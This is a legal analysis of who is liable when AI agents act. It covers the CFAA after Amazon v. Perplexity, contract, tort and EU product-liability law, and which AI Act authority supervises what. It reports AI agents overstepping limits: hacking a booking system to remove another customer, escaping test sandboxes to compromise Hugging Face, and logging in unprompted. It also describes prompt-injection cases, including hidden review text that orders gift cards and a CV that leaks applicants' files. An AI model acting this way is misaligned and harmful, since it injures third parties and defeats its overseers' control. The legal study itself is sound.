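The law professor Orin Kerr proposed a different approach two months before the ruling. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) applies a test that he first developed for shared passwords. Someone who is given a password by an account holder may use the account, but only when acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr compares this to an employee who is given the key to his employer's home to feed the pets. The employee may go in to feed them, but not to search the desk.

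One objection to the comparison is that the employer owns the home, while U does not own the shop's servers. Kerr answers that a website that gives someone an account gives rights to the account holder "and her agents". If Kerr is right, U's consent would be enough for the paper order, wherever the agent ran.

Building on Kerr's test, Wu (2026) proposes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that courts presume a vendor shares the user's authorisation while its agent carries out the user's task. The website owner could rebut this by showing that a particular visit served the vendor's own ends. If Firm I's agent ordered U's paper and then copied the shop's prices into a database that Firm I sells, the presumption would cover the order but not the copying. The presumption might leave the result in *Power Ventures* unchanged, because the court described Power as continuing "its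 campaign" on Facebook's computers, which suggests that Power was serving its own ends.

Wu's test fits the purpose of the CFAA better than a test based on a computer's location, but it is harder to apply. The shop sees the agent's requests but not U's instruction, so it often can't tell whose purpose a visit served. Wu expects the shop could identify the requests on its own servers and obtain the rest from the vendor during a lawsuit. That doesn't help a shop decide today whether to block the agent. No court has adopted the test for AI agents, so a vendor has to plan around the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

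### A test for three designs

Firm I can apply that reasoning by checking which computer contacts the website and who decided on the visit.

| Design | Computer that contacts the shop | Who decides on the visit | Argument that the vendor gains access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the user's computer | The user's | The user | Weak |
| Agent in the vendor's cloud browser | The vendor's | The user | Fairly strong |
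| Agent that acts unprompted | Either | The vendor or the agent | Uncertain on the user's computer; strong in the vendor's cloud or if the visit serves the vendor |

#### An agent on the user's computer

Firm I's desktop agent closely resembles Comet because it runs on U's computer, and U's browser sends the requests to the shop. The clicks come from Firm M's model, but sending instructions did not by itself make Perplexity the one who gained access, so the argument against Firm M is weak too.

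Firm I could lose this advantage through a small technical change, such as sending the agent's traffic through its own servers to make the visits harder to block. The shop would then receive requests from Firm I's machines, even though the agent still ran on U's computer. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls a similar arrangement in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through various internet addresses connected with RMG. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories.

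#### An agent in the vendor's cloud browser

Some agents use a browser on the vendor's servers. When OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said the agent worked on "its own virtual computer". If Firm I offered U such a service, Firm I's machine would log in to the shop and receive U's account pages. Firm I could then no longer say that its computers never contacted the shop's, and the facts would be much closer to *Power Ventures*. Cooley also sees more risk in agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

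Firm I would still have a reasonable defence. U chose the shop and asked for the paper, so Firm I could argue that U used a rented computer as a tool. Goldman mentions a copyright case about Cablevision, which recorded television programmes on its own equipment at customers' request. The court treated the customers as the makers of the copies because they pressed the button. A court might treat U the same way, though copying a programme and entering a computer are different acts under different statutes.

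If that defence failed, the court would turn to authorisation. Under *Power Ventures*, U's consent would probably not protect Firm I after the shop had objected in its letter. A vendor that runs a cloud browser should therefore have someone read such letters promptly and be able to switch the agent off for a single website.

The analysis is more complicated if Firm I rents the browser from another company. That company's machine contacts the shop, but the company may not know what the agent is doing there. Holding the company responsible and ignoring Firm I would make little sense, so a court would probably have to look at who controls the session.

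#### An agent that acts unprompted

"Unprompted" can mean several things. If U tells the agent to buy paper whenever the price falls below $20, and it places an order at three in the morning while U is asleep, U has still chosen the task, so the timing should not change who gains access to the website.

The analysis changes if Firm I decides on the visit. Suppose its agent logs in to every user's shop accounts each night to look for offers that earn Firm I a commission. The requests may leave from the users' computers, but no user asked for them and they serve Firm I's business. There is a strong argument that Firm I controls the agent in the way the Ninth Circuit left open. Kerr's and Wu's tests would also count against Firm I, because the agent is no longer carrying out the user's task.

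The hardest case is an agent that itself chooses which site to enter. Suppose U asks for paper from one shop, the shop has none, and the agent logs in to another shop using a password saved in the browser. The CFAA requires intentional access, and it is doubtful whether U or Firm I intended this visit, since neither picked the second shop. That shop could argue that U authorised whatever was necessary to get the paper, or that Firm I built an agent that finds its own way round obstacles. The problem is realistic, because models have entered outside companies' systems during security tests without anyone telling them to.

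Greater autonomy reduces the user's control over each step, but it may also reduce the vendor's, so it doesn't clearly show that the vendor is in control. A court would have to decide whether designing the agent and setting its limits gave the vendor enough control. Firm I could make its position clearer by having the agent ask U before it logs in to a website that U has not named.

### What website owners can still do

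The August ruling took away one legal option that website owners in the Ninth Circuit had against agents, at least those built like Comet. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

#### Contract and tort claims

Amazon's conditions apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". As IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes, those words bind Amazon's customers, not Perplexity. A shop that relies on similar terms has a fairly simple claim against U and a harder one against Firm I. The claim against Firm I is stronger if Firm I opened an account with the shop to test the agent, because it may then have accepted the same terms.

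The *hiQ* case shows how useful a contract can be to a website. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), hiQ won on the CFAA in 2022, but the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. The case is less helpful against a vendor that has no agreement with the website, because hiQ was a party to the agreement it broke.

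Tort law may fill that gap. Wilson Sonsini mentions tortious interference, which here would mean that Firm I knowingly got its customers to break their contracts with the shop. The shop's letter would help show that Firm I knew about the terms. The shop might also claim trespass to chattels, which protects movable property such as servers. That claim would be much stronger if agents had slowed down the shop's website than if they had only bought paper. Website owners may also have claims under copyright law, or under the rules against bypassing technical protection for copyrighted works.

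#### Blocking and identification

Many website owners will prefer to block an agent, since a block takes effect immediately and doesn't require going to court. Constantin reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September 2026, after Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's conditions. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

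Blocking an agent works only if the website's owner can recognise it. If the agent doesn't identify itself, the owner has to look for signs in its behaviour. Amazon's engineers, for example, studied network traffic and browser data to build a digital "fingerprint" of Comet. The vendor can then change the agent to look more like an ordinary browser, and the owner has to find a new way to recognise it.

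Courts have not settled whether getting around such a block violates the CFAA. Ropes & Gray reads *Van Buren* as giving the most protection to data behind clear technical gates, such as login pages. Wu argues that Amazon's block was not a gate, because the customer's password still worked and Amazon objected only to the customer's software. The Ninth Circuit did not have to choose between these views. Wu's argument is plausible for a customer with a valid account, but building a product on it would be rash. If Firm I adopted a disguise right after receiving the shop's letter, that would look bad in almost any lawsuit, including one about interference with contracts.

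The dispute over identification is difficult because a label that lets a website manage agents also lets it exclude them. A shop could use the label to slow down an agent that sends too many requests, or to ask for the customer's confirmation before payment. The shop could also block every agent that compares its prices with a competitor's. The EU AI Act does not obviously resolve this, because its disclosure duty for agents covers their dealings with people, not with a shop's server.

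Firm I would do better to identify its agent and accept that some shops will refuse it. It will lose some sales to less scrupulous competitors, but it will have a much stronger defense against claims that it deceived anyone. It can also make agreements with shops that want the business. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, lets AI agents find products and pay through its own system, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have published a standard for purchases through agents. These arrangements avoid the conflict over consent, but only for shops that choose to join.

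### What the ruling means for the user

The Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who gains access, which makes the user the obvious target for a shop that objects. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users. The judges evidently did not want that result, since they interpreted the statute narrowly partly to protect users from criminal liability.

U's risk under the CFAA seems small while U's account remains open. U is entitled to log in, and *Van Buren* makes it hard to treat a breach of website rules as a federal crime. The risk rises if the shop closes U's account and tells U to stay away. If U then has the agent open another account under a different name, the shop can argue that it has withdrawn U's own permission, as Facebook withdrew Power's.

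Losing the account is a more realistic danger. IAPP reports that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts at first, then reversed the decision. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had terminated the account of anyone who used the Assistant, perhaps because the suspensions were brief or were never raised in court. Suing or excluding customers is bad for business, so a large shop has good reason to pursue the agent's vendor instead.

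An account closure could do much more harm to Employer D. If its recruiters send the agent into a professional networking site that forbids automated tools, the site may close the company account that all of them use. D should check the terms of each website it regularly logs in to, and ask for written permission where the terms exclude agents. Firm I can help by telling its customers which websites have sent it letters objecting to the agent, since customers who don't know about an objection may lose their accounts.

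The CFAA ruling has no force in the EU, so when a European customer's agent enters an online shop there, Firm I has to check the contract and computer crime laws of the country concerned instead.

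## Working out who is liable when an agent causes harm

Someone harmed by an AI agent usually wants compensation, which the agent itself can't pay. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that AI agents have no legal personality, so a court has to attribute the harm to a person or a company. Most claims take one of four routes.

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Usual defendant |
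|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement, a breach of it and a resulting loss | The other party to the agreement |
| Negligence | A duty to take care, a failure to do so, and foreseeable harm that the failure caused | Anyone in the chain who was careless |
| Product liability | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link between them | The manufacturer of the product or of a faulty component |
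| Law of principals and agents | For a contract, that the agent had real or apparent authority; for a wrong, that an employee committed it in the course of work | The person or company for whom the agent or employee acted |

The best way to work out who is liable depends on why the agent acted as it did. The user may have ordered the harmful act, the agent may have chosen it while pursuing a lawful goal, or an outsider may have planted instructions that the agent followed.

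### Harm that the user ordered

Suppose a user, U, tells the agent to log in to a former flatmate's cloud storage with an old password and delete her photographs. The flatmate can sue U for a deliberate wrong, just as if U had clicked the delete button, and she doesn't have to prove carelessness. U has probably also committed a crime. US federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if that person had performed it directly, so having used software doesn't excuse U. Contract law is little help to the flatmate because she has no agreement with U about the photographs.

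If one of Employer D's recruiters gives a similar order to further D's business, the flatmate may be able to sue D, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. This rule applies easily here because the recruiter is a person. D would have a good defence if the recruiter was pursuing a private grudge.

The flatmate might prefer to sue Firm I, which has more money than U. In negligence, she would have to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented the deletion. That is difficult if U only typed "log in and clear this folder", because the agent could not tell whose folder it was. It is easier if U wrote that the account belonged to someone else who must not find out. Courts often hold that a user's deliberate wrong breaks the causal link to the supplier, but they are less willing to do so when the supplier should have guarded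 against the risk of that wrong.

### Harm that the agent chose

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class.

#### Purchases the user did not want

A more ordinary mistake is a wrong order. Suppose U asks for one box of printer paper and the agent orders forty.

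In the United States, a user can't escape a contract just because no person saw the order their agent placed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects the validity of contracts made by "electronic agents", as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

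U could still dispute that attribution. The official commentary on the uniform act starts from the rule that people are responsible for the results of the tools they use. But the act's drafters, who finished in 1999, had in mind programs that followed preset steps, and expected courts to adapt if programs became autonomous. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that the answer will depend on how much authority the consumer delegated, whether the consumer's setup gave others reason to rely on the agent, and what confirmations the process included.

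On that approach, U would probably have to pay for the forty boxes. U authorised only one, but the shop saw a valid login and a saved card, and some customers do need forty. If the agent had ordered four thousand boxes for a small flat, U would have a better argument, because a seller generally can't hold a buyer to a mistake that the seller should have noticed.

The uniform act also lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the error. This probably doesn't cover a mistake by U's own agent, and most shops show a confirmation page anyway. In the EU, national contract law determines whether U is bound. The question matters less for paper there, because consumers can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days without giving a reason.

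#### False statements to customers

A business may have to pay for what its agent tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision is final but does not bind other courts.

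A German court took a similar view in June 2026. According to *AI and Liability*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

#### Negligence and California's AB 316

The person who lost her place in the fitness class had no contract with the agent's user, so negligence would be a natural claim. To hold the user liable, she would have to show that a reasonable person would have supervised the agent more closely or given it less access. She could also sue the integrator, arguing that its program should have stopped the agent from bypassing the booking system's controls. The model provider might be liable if it failed to test for such behaviour or to warn integrators about it.

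Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, is broad enough to cover Firm M, Firm I, Employer D and User U. AB 316 only removes a defence, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong.

Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained, according to the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). Defendants can therefore still raise the agent's autonomy in a different form. Firm I may not plead that the agent acted alone, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent hacking a booking system to reserve a place in a class.

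That argument became much weaker in the summer of 2026, when several laboratories disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and see it as evidence of poor safeguards.

Claimants may not need to explain how the model reached its decision. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances without examining the underlying data. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that removes a stranger's booking, though the claimant would still need to connect the fault to a particular company. This is harder when U's agent passes part of the task to a second company's agent, which relies on a third company's tool. Srinivasan (2026) criticises AB 316 for assuming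 a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and wants lawmakers to require systems that make an agent's actions traceable.

#### Why an agent is not quite an employee

An employer's liability for an employee's actions depends on the employee having committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. It would be simpler to treat agents like employees and hold users liable for whatever their agents do wrong, but software has no legal duties and so cannot breach one. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies this problem. A court could ask whether a person would have committed a tort by doing the same thing, though LawAI warns that this comparison may overlook important differences between people and AI systems.

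The law of principals and agents can apply more easily to a software vendor than to the software itself, because a vendor is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. A federal court in California allowed claims to proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, it let the age claim go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* described the case as an early preview of how courts might assign liability.

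Firm I is less exposed to liability than Workday because it sells a general-purpose tool, and D's recruiters decide to use it for ranking. If Firm I sold a recruitment edition, its position would be closer to Workday's. In either case, D would remain responsible for its own hiring decisions.

### What the EU's Product Liability Directive changes

In Europe, the fitness customer might not have to prove negligence. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, whether run on the user's computer or in the cloud. But only private individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for certain kinds of damage.

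| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes U's family photographs, which have no backup | Yes, as destruction of data |
| Deletes photographs that U can download again at no cost | Probably not, because U has no material loss |
| Turns off the heating through an app in freezing weather, so that a pipe bursts and damages U's furniture | Yes, as damage to property |
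| Orders forty boxes of paper instead of one | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Ranks a job applicant unfairly | No, because discrimination alone does not trigger liability |
| Deletes D's customer records | No, because D is a company and uses the data professionally |

The directive would not cover the fitness customer either, because losing a place in a class is neither an injury nor damage to her property. She would have to rely on national law.

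#### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Firm I cannot make an unsafe agent safe by listing in the instructions everything that might go wrong. Nor can it use the agent's unpredictability as a defence. A recital to the European Union's product liability directive states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

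U must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once U has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order Firm I to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if Firm I fails to do so, or if U shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, U need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Firm I can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

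U may be able to sue Firm M as well. The directive covers components, including intangible ones, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either manufacturer if both are liable. The recitals mention providers of AI systems rather than models, but a model is software, so Firm M very probably counts as a component manufacturer. Firm M can defend itself by proving that the defect came from Firm I's design, for example because Firm I removed a confirmation step before deletions.

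Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But if Firm I controlled a later update, it can't avoid liability merely because the defect arrived in that update.

#### When the new rules start

According to the European Parliament, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a later correction changed this to products marketed after 8 December. Either way, an older version of Firm I's agent falls under the previous directive, which dates from 1985 and does not mention software. A large enough update could bring the agent under the new rules, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

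EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, but Reed Smith found in its summer survey that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. An individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national rules. Courts would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

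#### The AI Liability Directive that never arrived

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output or its failure to act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

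The withdrawal matters most for losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes. An applicant whom D's agent ranks unfairly may have claims under discrimination or data protection rules, which sometimes make proof easier. If she sues Firm I for negligence, however, national procedural rules determine what evidence about the agent she can obtain.

### Harm caused by an outsider's hidden instructions

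Suppose a product review on a shop's website contains text that people can't see. The text instructs any agent reading the page to buy €300 of gift cards and email the codes to an unknown address, and a user's agent does so. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, warns that attacks like this could trick agents into purchases that conflict with their users' instructions. He also criticises EU consumer law for assuming that a person reads the information sellers must disclose.

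The attacker is liable for fraud but will usually be impossible to find. U's contract with the shop may still stand, because the shop received an order from U's account and had no obvious reason to doubt it. If the shop planted the text itself, U could have the contract set aside for fraud. If the shop left the review up after complaints, U could argue that it was negligent.

U's negligence claim against Firm I is stronger than the flatmate's claim in the photograph case. Vendors have warned about prompt injection for years, and requiring approval before the agent sent a gift card code to a new address would have prevented the loss. Firm I could argue that U should have supervised the agent, particularly if U had switched off those approvals. In California, AB 316 would allow this evidence of shared fault, and Firm I could also blame the attacker.

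The Product Liability Directive does not cover the €300 because it is a purely economic loss. It would apply if the hidden text had caused the agent to delete U's photographs. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, and the European Union gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. Firm I would also struggle to use the defence for undiscoverable defects, because it depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, not on whether anyone knew how to eliminate it. U would still have to prove that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is harder if every competing agent has the same weakness.

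For D, the bigger danger is an instruction hidden in a CV. If the instruction makes the agent email other applicants' files to an outsider, those applicants may claim compensation from D under the GDPR, including for distress. To avoid liability, D would have to prove that it was not in any way responsible for the leak.

### When laboratories' models break into other companies

The hardest cases of 2026 happened before any customer was involved. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, the data the agents reached was fairly harmless, consisting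 of answers to a hacking benchmark. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four of its own incidents, explaining that its models had been told they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

#### Who could be sued

The laboratory is the obvious defendant because it may have built the model, written the program around it and run the test. If it did all three, it can't shift responsibility to an integrator or customer. An outside firm that set up the test environment could also be liable.

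A hacked company would most naturally sue for negligence. It would have to show that a careful laboratory would have isolated the test properly, which seems fairly easy if someone left an internet connection open by mistake. Proving a recoverable loss may be harder, because many US courts limit negligence claims for purely economic losses. The company might have to argue that the intrusion damaged its property or that the laboratory owed it a special duty.

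Product liability fits these incidents poorly. A laboratory that has not released the model can argue that it never put a product on the market, and the EU product liability directive doesn't compensate companies. Contract law helps only if the laboratory accepted the victim's terms, for example by opening an account with it.

Tech Policy Press published an argument for holding developers strictly liable, meaning they would be liable even if they took reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to do this under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

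#### Whether anyone committed a crime

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, observes that the law would be clear if a person had done the same thing. A criminal charge is difficult here because the CFAA requires intentional access, and the staff who ran these tests apparently meant the models to attack only simulated targets. Carelessness about the internet connection is not enough, since even the offence of recklessly damaging a computer requires intentional access.

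Prosecutors can't use the model's own apparent purpose to supply the missing intent. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping agent a tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and a company's criminal intent normally has to come from the people who work for it. The outcome could be different if a laboratory repeated a test after learning that the environment leaked. US courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An engineer who suspected that the targets were real and chose not to check would therefore face much greater legal risk than one who made an honest mistake.

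For now, civil claims and regulators look more likely to produce results. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident.

### How contracts move the loss

After an injured person wins, the companies may still argue about which of them pays. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from another. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, often including claims by outsiders. Neither binds a person who never agreed to it. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, write that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators".

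In a hypothetical California case, D's agent is told to free up storage space and deletes files belonging to Company O, which had shared a folder with D. O loses $400,000. A court finds D, Firm I and Firm M all negligent and assigns 50% of the fault to D, 30% to Firm I and 20% to Firm M. Under California's rules for economic damages, O can collect the full $400,000 from any of them, and it chooses D.

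D can then ask the others to contribute according to their fault, but two contracts affect what happens next:

- D's contract with Firm I caps everything D can recover from Firm I at $30,000.
- In its contract with Firm M, Firm I has promised to cover any loss Firm M suffers from claims about the agent.

D therefore gets $30,000 from Firm I instead of $120,000. D has no contract with Firm M, so the cap doesn't affect its claim against Firm M, which pays $80,000. Firm M then recovers that $80,000 from Firm I.

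| | Share based on fault | Final cost after the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Employer D | $200,000 | $290,000 |
| Firm I | $120,000 | $110,000 |
| Firm M | $80,000 | $0 |
| Total | $400,000 | $400,000 |

O receives its $400,000 in either case. If D were bankrupt, O could sue Firm I for the full amount, and the $30,000 cap would be no defence because O never signed that contract. Firm I might then bear the entire loss, since the indemnity would require it to reimburse Firm M for any contribution Firm M made. An integrator should therefore check that its insurance covers the whole claim, not only the cap it has negotiated with its customers.

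Real disputes would be less clear-cut, because courts interpret caps and indemnities closely and may refuse to apply them to serious misconduct. The EU's Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, but it leaves them largely free to divide the cost between themselves. For example, a company that builds a small supplier's software into its product can agree to give up its claim against that supplier.

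### Whether developers should pay more

The reform debate is mainly about how much of the loss model developers should bear. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules. But experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents, and Congress is drafting bills.

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their systems do. He has long argued for strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must compensate anyone they injure, even if they took reasonable precautions, because precautions don't eliminate the danger. The comparison fits the laboratory incidents quite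 well but is less convincing for an agent that makes a routine mistake, such as ordering too much paper.

Strict liability would also cover harm that happens despite reasonable care, which negligence law does not. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. If Firm M does everything a careful developer would and its model still hacks a stranger, the stranger's negligence claim against Firm M fails and they may have to bear the loss.

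The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes two further parts of Weil's plan, which address disasters too large for any company to pay for: compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an accident costs $1 million but had a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The larger disaster would bankrupt the developer, so the developer might never pay for it. Adding that disaster's expected cost, $100 million, to the damages for the smaller accident would make the developer take the risk seriously in advance. But nobody can calculate such odds reliably, and a hundredfold award would face serious constitutional problems because the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the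 compensation.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The running example shows such gaps: U has no contract with Firm M, the EU directive excludes most financial losses, and an outsider suing in negligence would need evidence about Firm M's training and testing. Weil's strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but the outsider would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which may be difficult if Firm I's program and D's settings also contributed.

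The main alternative is to hold liable the party that controls how the agent is used. Schneier would treat AI agents as the legal agents of whoever deploys them, so a business could not excuse itself by blaming faulty AI, just as it could not by blaming a bad employee. This gives the injured person a defendant they can identify. It also fits the argument in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) that AI disrupts traditional liability law less than people assume. Kevin Frazier worries that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) sets out to rebut his views in *The Case for AI Liability*.

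But deployers do not control everything an agent does. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. A user can decide whether to give the agent a credit card but can't retrain a model that tries to get around a booking system's security when a fitness class is full.

Liability could reasonably fall on whoever made the decision that led to the harm. D should pay if it ranked applicants with an agent that Firm I had ruled out for recruitment. Firm I should pay if it let the agent delete files without approval. Firm M should pay if its model tends to break into systems when it meets an obstacle, particularly if Firm M knew this from its tests. The law could let victims recover their full losses from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost, so that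 victims don't have to work out each company's share.

Higher liability could discourage those tests. Ramakrishnan warns in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of lawsuits may deter developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since evidence that Firm M knew about a danger would help the people suing it. Strict liability would reduce this problem, because Firm M would have to pay whether or not it had known, but an internal report could still help a claimant prove causation or obtain punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks governments or credible independent experts must check that developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed.

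## Finding which authority can act and what it can do

A public authority can order a company to change its agent or take it off the market, even if no injured person is willing to sue for compensation. The AI Act divides this work between the EU's AI Office and the market surveillance authorities of the member countries. The 2026 amendments changed this division, so a complainant or a company first has to find out which authority is responsible.

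### Who supervises what

The dividing line is in Article 75(1), which the European Union rewrote in July 2026. These questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Does the problem concern a general-purpose model itself? The AI Office supervises these models, whoever makes them.
2. Does it concern a company that only uses an AI system? A national authority supervises that company, unless the company is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. An undertaking is an economic unit, which can include several companies under common control.
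3. Is the system itself a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? The AI Office supervises its provider. The European Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), generally once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.
4. Did the provider, or another company in the same undertaking, also develop the general-purpose model inside the system? The AI Office usually supervises the provider here too.
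5. If none of these applies, a national authority supervises the provider.

The fourth rule has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for systems related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that the EU's own institutions use.

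Recital 31 justifies the AI Office's role by its existing exclusive authority over models and by the reach of the systems linked to them. Neither reason applies to an employer with a few recruiters, and the recital leaves such deployers under national supervision. National supervision is also practical, because one office could hardly inspect every business that uses an agent, and judging how Employer D treated its applicants may require knowledge of local employment law.

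### Two similar agents with different supervisors

Suppose Firm M starts selling its own desktop agent. It runs on the same model as Firm I's agent, operates the same programs and makes much the same mistakes.

| Agent | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises Employer D as its user |
|---|---|---|
| Firm M's own agent | AI Office | National authority |
| Firm I's agent, built on M's model | National authority | National authority |
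| Firm I's agent after M buys Firm I | AI Office | National authority |
| An agent that a very large marketplace builds into its site under its own name | AI Office | National authority |

The AI Office supervises M's model in every row. A defect in Firm I's agent may therefore concern two authorities, one for the model and another for the program that carries out the clicks. The two authorities might also disagree about similar products. For example, if both vendors exclude recruitment in their terms but advertise an agent for "any office task", one authority could accept the exclusion and the other reject it. The Commission's guidelines should make such disagreement less likely, although they do not bind either authority.

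Firm I may also have to deal with several national authorities, because each polices its own market. Under the GDPR, one lead authority normally handles a company's cross-border cases, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

It is harder to tell which authority can act if employer D turns M's agent into a recruiting tool and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. M developed both the model and the software, which suggests the AI Office. But D is now the provider and has developed no model, which suggests the national authority. Choosing the national authority fits the rule's purpose better, since D has no special connection with the AI Office's work on models, but the rule's text doesn't settle the question.

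### From complaint to decision

Suppose M's agent has a setting that rates how enthusiastic applicants seem in recorded interviews, and D uses it. This probably breaks the ban on inferring emotions at work. A rejected applicant complains to the national authority, which can investigate D but has to leave M to the AI Office. The case against M would then go through these stages:

1. **Request.** The national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request that names M and sets out the facts, the rules M may have broken and the grounds for suspicion. Within four months, the AI Office must state that it intends to act or explain why it won't.
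2. **Information.** The AI Office can ask M for documents before it opens a formal investigation. M may decline a "simple request", but risks a fine if it answers falsely. If the AI Office makes the request by decision, M has to answer and can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice.
3. **Investigation.** With reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the AI Office can open an investigation and must notify M. It can order M to give it access to the agent, explain how the agent works and keep relevant data.
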